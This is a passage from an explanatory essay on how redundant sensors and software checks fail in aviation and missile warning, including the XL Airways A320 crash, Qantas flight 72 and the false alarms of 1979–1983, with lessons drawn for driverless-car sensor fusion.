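EASA therefore suggested adding a third sensor system to resolve disagreements between the two vanes. The FAA opposed the idea, according to Cyprus Mail (2021), and the regulators argued over whether pilots could already cope with losing a sensor. Boeing agreed to install a digital equivalent. In October 2020, Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, expected this "synthetic sensor" to take 20 to 24 months to develop, Fortune (2020) reported. He considered the repaired MAX safe without it but said a third source could make the plane even safer.

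It took six years for the FAA to approve the first model to include the system, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes the system as five software monitors that check the two existing vanes, although CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) mentions "an enhanced angle of attack sensor", which sounds like a new instrument.

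Each monitor tests whether a vane is behaving as expected for that stage of flight. The vane should briefly swing to a high angle at liftoff and read near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A bird strike can knock a vane to a very high angle and cut off the current that keeps it free of ice, so the two together indicate damage. When a vane fails a test, the software either blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show whether the left or right vane has failed. Boeing has also added a switch to silence the stick shaker, as the Canadian regulator had demanded.

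These monitors can identify which vane is faulty, which a comparison of two vanes cannot do. They might also catch two vanes that fail in the same way, because the software checks each against its expected behaviour as well as against the other. The rule that would have flagged a jump from 35 to 85 miles an hour on an altered road sign works similarly. But such checks catch only the kinds of failure their designers anticipated.

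Boeing says that its engineers searched several million flight records and that the monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack sensor failure in them. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own claim, and the engineers may have designed the monitors with some of those failures in mind. Boeing also gives no figure for how often the software would reject a working vane.

Most of the MAX fleet will get the system later. The law, set out in FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), requires it on new MAX aircraft from one year after the MAX 10's approval and on every MAX in operation after three years. Those deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029. FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* adds that Boeing must bear the cost. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max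 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Canada's regulator expected to approve the MAX 10 within weeks and Boeing expected the first deliveries in 2027.

### Two frozen sensors out of three

EASA's proposal for a third source is reasonable, but a third vane would not always have been enough. The Airbus A320 already has three angle-of-attack sensors, and its flight computers compare them so that one bad reading does not control the aircraft. In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased A320 to Air New Zealand. According to FlightGlobal, French investigators found that maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the handover flight without protecting the sensors. Water entered at least two of them and froze at cruising altitude.

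*XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008), an account of the accident, reports that sensors 1 and 2 froze at 32,000 feet and stayed frozen until the end of the flight. Because their values matched, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all three sensors read 4 degrees when the first two freeze. As long as the aircraft flies steadily, the third also reads about 4, so comparing them reveals no fault. An hour later the aircraft slows down and its true angle rises to 15 degrees. The sensors now read 4, 4 and 15, so a majority vote selects 4, and a safeguard that should act at 15 degrees stays inactive.

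The crew of flight 888T were relying on this safeguard when they deliberately slowed down to show that the aircraft's computers would prevent a stall. When nothing happened at the expected speed, they kept slowing, and the aircraft stalled at low altitude. It crashed into the Mediterranean off Canet-Plage, near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. *Hands across the sea* (2011), which members of the French investigation bureau presented to other investigators, describes the crew as "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protection. A pilot who is checking a safeguard allows for it to fail, and so leaves enough height to recover.

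The pilots would probably not have flown so slowly at that height on an ordinary flight, so the vote was only part of the cause. Still, the computers rejected a correct reading because two wrong ones agreed. Rinsing had caused both errors, which made this a common-cause failure.

Other kinds of evidence could have exposed the error. In level flight, lift has to equal weight, and lift depends on the square of the airspeed. If an aircraft slows by 30% without changing its flaps, wings at the same angle to the airflow would produce only about half as much lift (0.7² = 0.49), so the angle has to increase. A reading stuck at 4 degrees during that slowdown therefore can't be right. Software could also check whether a vane has stopped moving, since a working one should move a little in rough air.

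### Bad data that passed a good filter

On Qantas flight 72, by contrast, the majority was correct, but the flight computers still acted on false data. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008. The A330 has three units that supply its other systems with data on airspeed, altitude, motion and angle of attack. One of them began to send intermittent false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down.

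The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, according to FlightGlobal. A second, milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. The ATSB noted in an interim report that the other two units had worked correctly throughout.

The computers had software to reject spikes, and the investigators judged it generally very effective. But it could not handle several spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart. Suppose a simplified filter detects a spike, uses the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepts the next reading. A single short spike does no harm, because it is over before the filter accepts a new reading. But if a second spike arrives exactly 1.2 seconds after the first, the filter accepts it.

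This is strong evidence that combined systems have failures of their own. The aircraft had enough correct data to stay level, and engineers had written an explicit rule for handling bad values. They missed the flaw in that rule even though they could read it, which they couldn't do with the weighting inside a learned fusion network.

Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding that the QF72 dive was the only one known to have this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That is a very good record for an aircraft, but a million cars driven for an hour a day would cover 28 million hours in four weeks. An equally rare flaw in their software could therefore cause an accident about once a month.

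The investigators never found out what triggered the spikes. Airbus redesigned the algorithm anyway, and the new version should prevent a repeat whatever the trigger was. Carmakers can likewise limit the effect of a single false lidar distance without knowing what caused it.

### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

For missile warning, the United States chose sensors that rely on different physics, a practice officials called dual phenomenology. The best public account is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). Satellites detected the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor shortly after launch, and ground-based radars then detected the missile itself by its reflected radio waves. A fire or a patch of sunlight might look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but neither would produce a radar track of an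 object flying towards North America.

A sensor can be more sensitive when a second, different sensor is there to check its detections. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites had to avoid missing any launch without swamping officers with irrelevant detections. When data was unclear, officers at four command posts discussed it in a missile display conference. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine ones, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. If a threat still seemed possible, they called in senior commanders for a threat assessment conference, which happened four times in those 18 months. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

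| Threat assessment conference | What set it off | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch report | Interpretation of a real object |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the warning computers | Computers |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet forces launched four missiles in training, and the projected target area of one looked unusual | Interpretation of a real launch |
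| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages | Communications equipment |

Waiting for the main radars to confirm a satellite warning would take several of the about 30 minutes an intercontinental missile needed to reach its target. Missiles launched from submarines could arrive sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts.

### False attacks from the computers

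The two most famous American false missile alarms arose downstream of the sensors. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian missile warning command, showed the Soviet Union firing hundreds of missiles, according to UPI (2019). Hart and Goldwater attribute this to simulated data accidentally fed into the computer system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, which accompanies declassified records of the alarms, similarly traces it to routine testing of an overworked computer.

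An attack simulation is supposed to look real, so officers could not have relied on oddities in the display to recognize it. They needed data directly from the satellites and radars, which would show no missiles.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's command post received warnings of its own.

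Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and the command posts were receiving different warnings. But an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew were still carrying out the steps of the earlier alert.

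The cause was a faulty chip in a device that assembled NORAD's messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Three days later, engineers ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and it produced another false warning, which led bomber crews to start their engines again.

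Dual phenomenology could not prevent this error because the chip was downstream of both kinds of sensor. The message could report an attack even when the satellites and radars both showed an empty sky. Officers caught the error because the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to all four command posts, so the independent path to the raw data mattered as much as the number of sensors.

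In response, NORAD stopped using the attack format for test messages, added checks that each message matched the data the computer had built it from, and installed a display of what it was sending to others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 1985 that a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures had caused the false warnings, and that the fixes had cost more than $16 million.

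The GAO also said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the country had been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Crews had started their engines, a reversible step, but senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before an attack. The senators are convincing on this point because their report sets out those steps. The GAO's phrase is also fair if a premature reaction includes getting bombers ready to take off.

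Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first. In June, the odd pattern and the conflicting numbers helped expose the error, but the same clues might have led officers to dismiss a real warning from a damaged system.

### Petrov and the satellite alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites' detectors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket motors.

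A second kind of sensor was the right remedy here, because sunlight on clouds cannot cause a false missile detection on radar. But Soviet radars could not detect missiles from the United States until some minutes after launch, so an empty radar screen gave Petrov little evidence at first. In interviews years later, he said he had also doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system.

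His judgement was right, but his argument about the number of missiles would have led him to dismiss a real but small attack. American officers had reasoned in much the same way three years earlier, when they relied on the implausibility of a pattern. Someone with different expectations might have reached a different conclusion from the same five launches. Soviet leaders feared an attack at the time, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). In 1981 the head of the KGB had told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.

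The alarms therefore call for different safeguards. Radar could correct the satellites' mistake in 1983. In 1979 and 1980, extra satellites or radars would have helped only if their data could reach people without passing through the faulty equipment. A driving system can fail in either way, as the projected pedestrian and Uber's discarded tracking history showed.

### How far this applies to a car

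The MAX's comparison of two vanes works because MCAS can switch off and leave a stable aircraft with two pilots. Some driver-assistance functions can also switch off. If the camera and the map disagree about a speed limit, cruise control can stop adjusting the speed and leave it to the driver. A driverless car has nobody to take over, and it can't switch off its detection of pedestrians while it is moving. Unlike an aircraft in flight, it can stop, though stopping takes distance and carries its own risks.

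A driver is also a weaker backup than a pilot. Three seconds was not enough for the trained Lion Air crew, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time. If regulators applied the FAA's requirement for the MAX to cars, carmakers could not rely on a driver's quick reaction to make a foreseeable failure safe. That would rule out many driver-assistance systems as they now work, which may be too strict if those systems prevent more crashes than they cause.

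Missile officers had minutes to telephone one another and look at the raw data. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, the car reaches her in 1.3 seconds. The car can't wait for a slow sensor to confirm a fast one, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do when its sensors disagree. Even the brief pause in the simplified spike filter would be dangerous here, because if the software ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds, the car would travel 18 metres before it began to respond.

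The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A false missile warning could have led to an irreversible attack, so officers had good reason to insist on confirmation before doing anything they could not undo. In a car, both kinds of error can injure people, but braking is at least partly reversible. Braking gently on one sensor's evidence is much like the bomber crews starting their engines and then shutting them down.

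The fix that carries over most easily is comparing a processed message with the original sensor data, because a computer can do it in milliseconds. In a driverless car, a separate program could check whether the lidar measurements show something solid on the planned path, even when the fused list of objects shows nothing there. This would catch some errors made inside the fusion software, which a validation layer cannot do if it works from that software's output. It would also make the car brake for some harmless objects, such as a drifting plastic bag.
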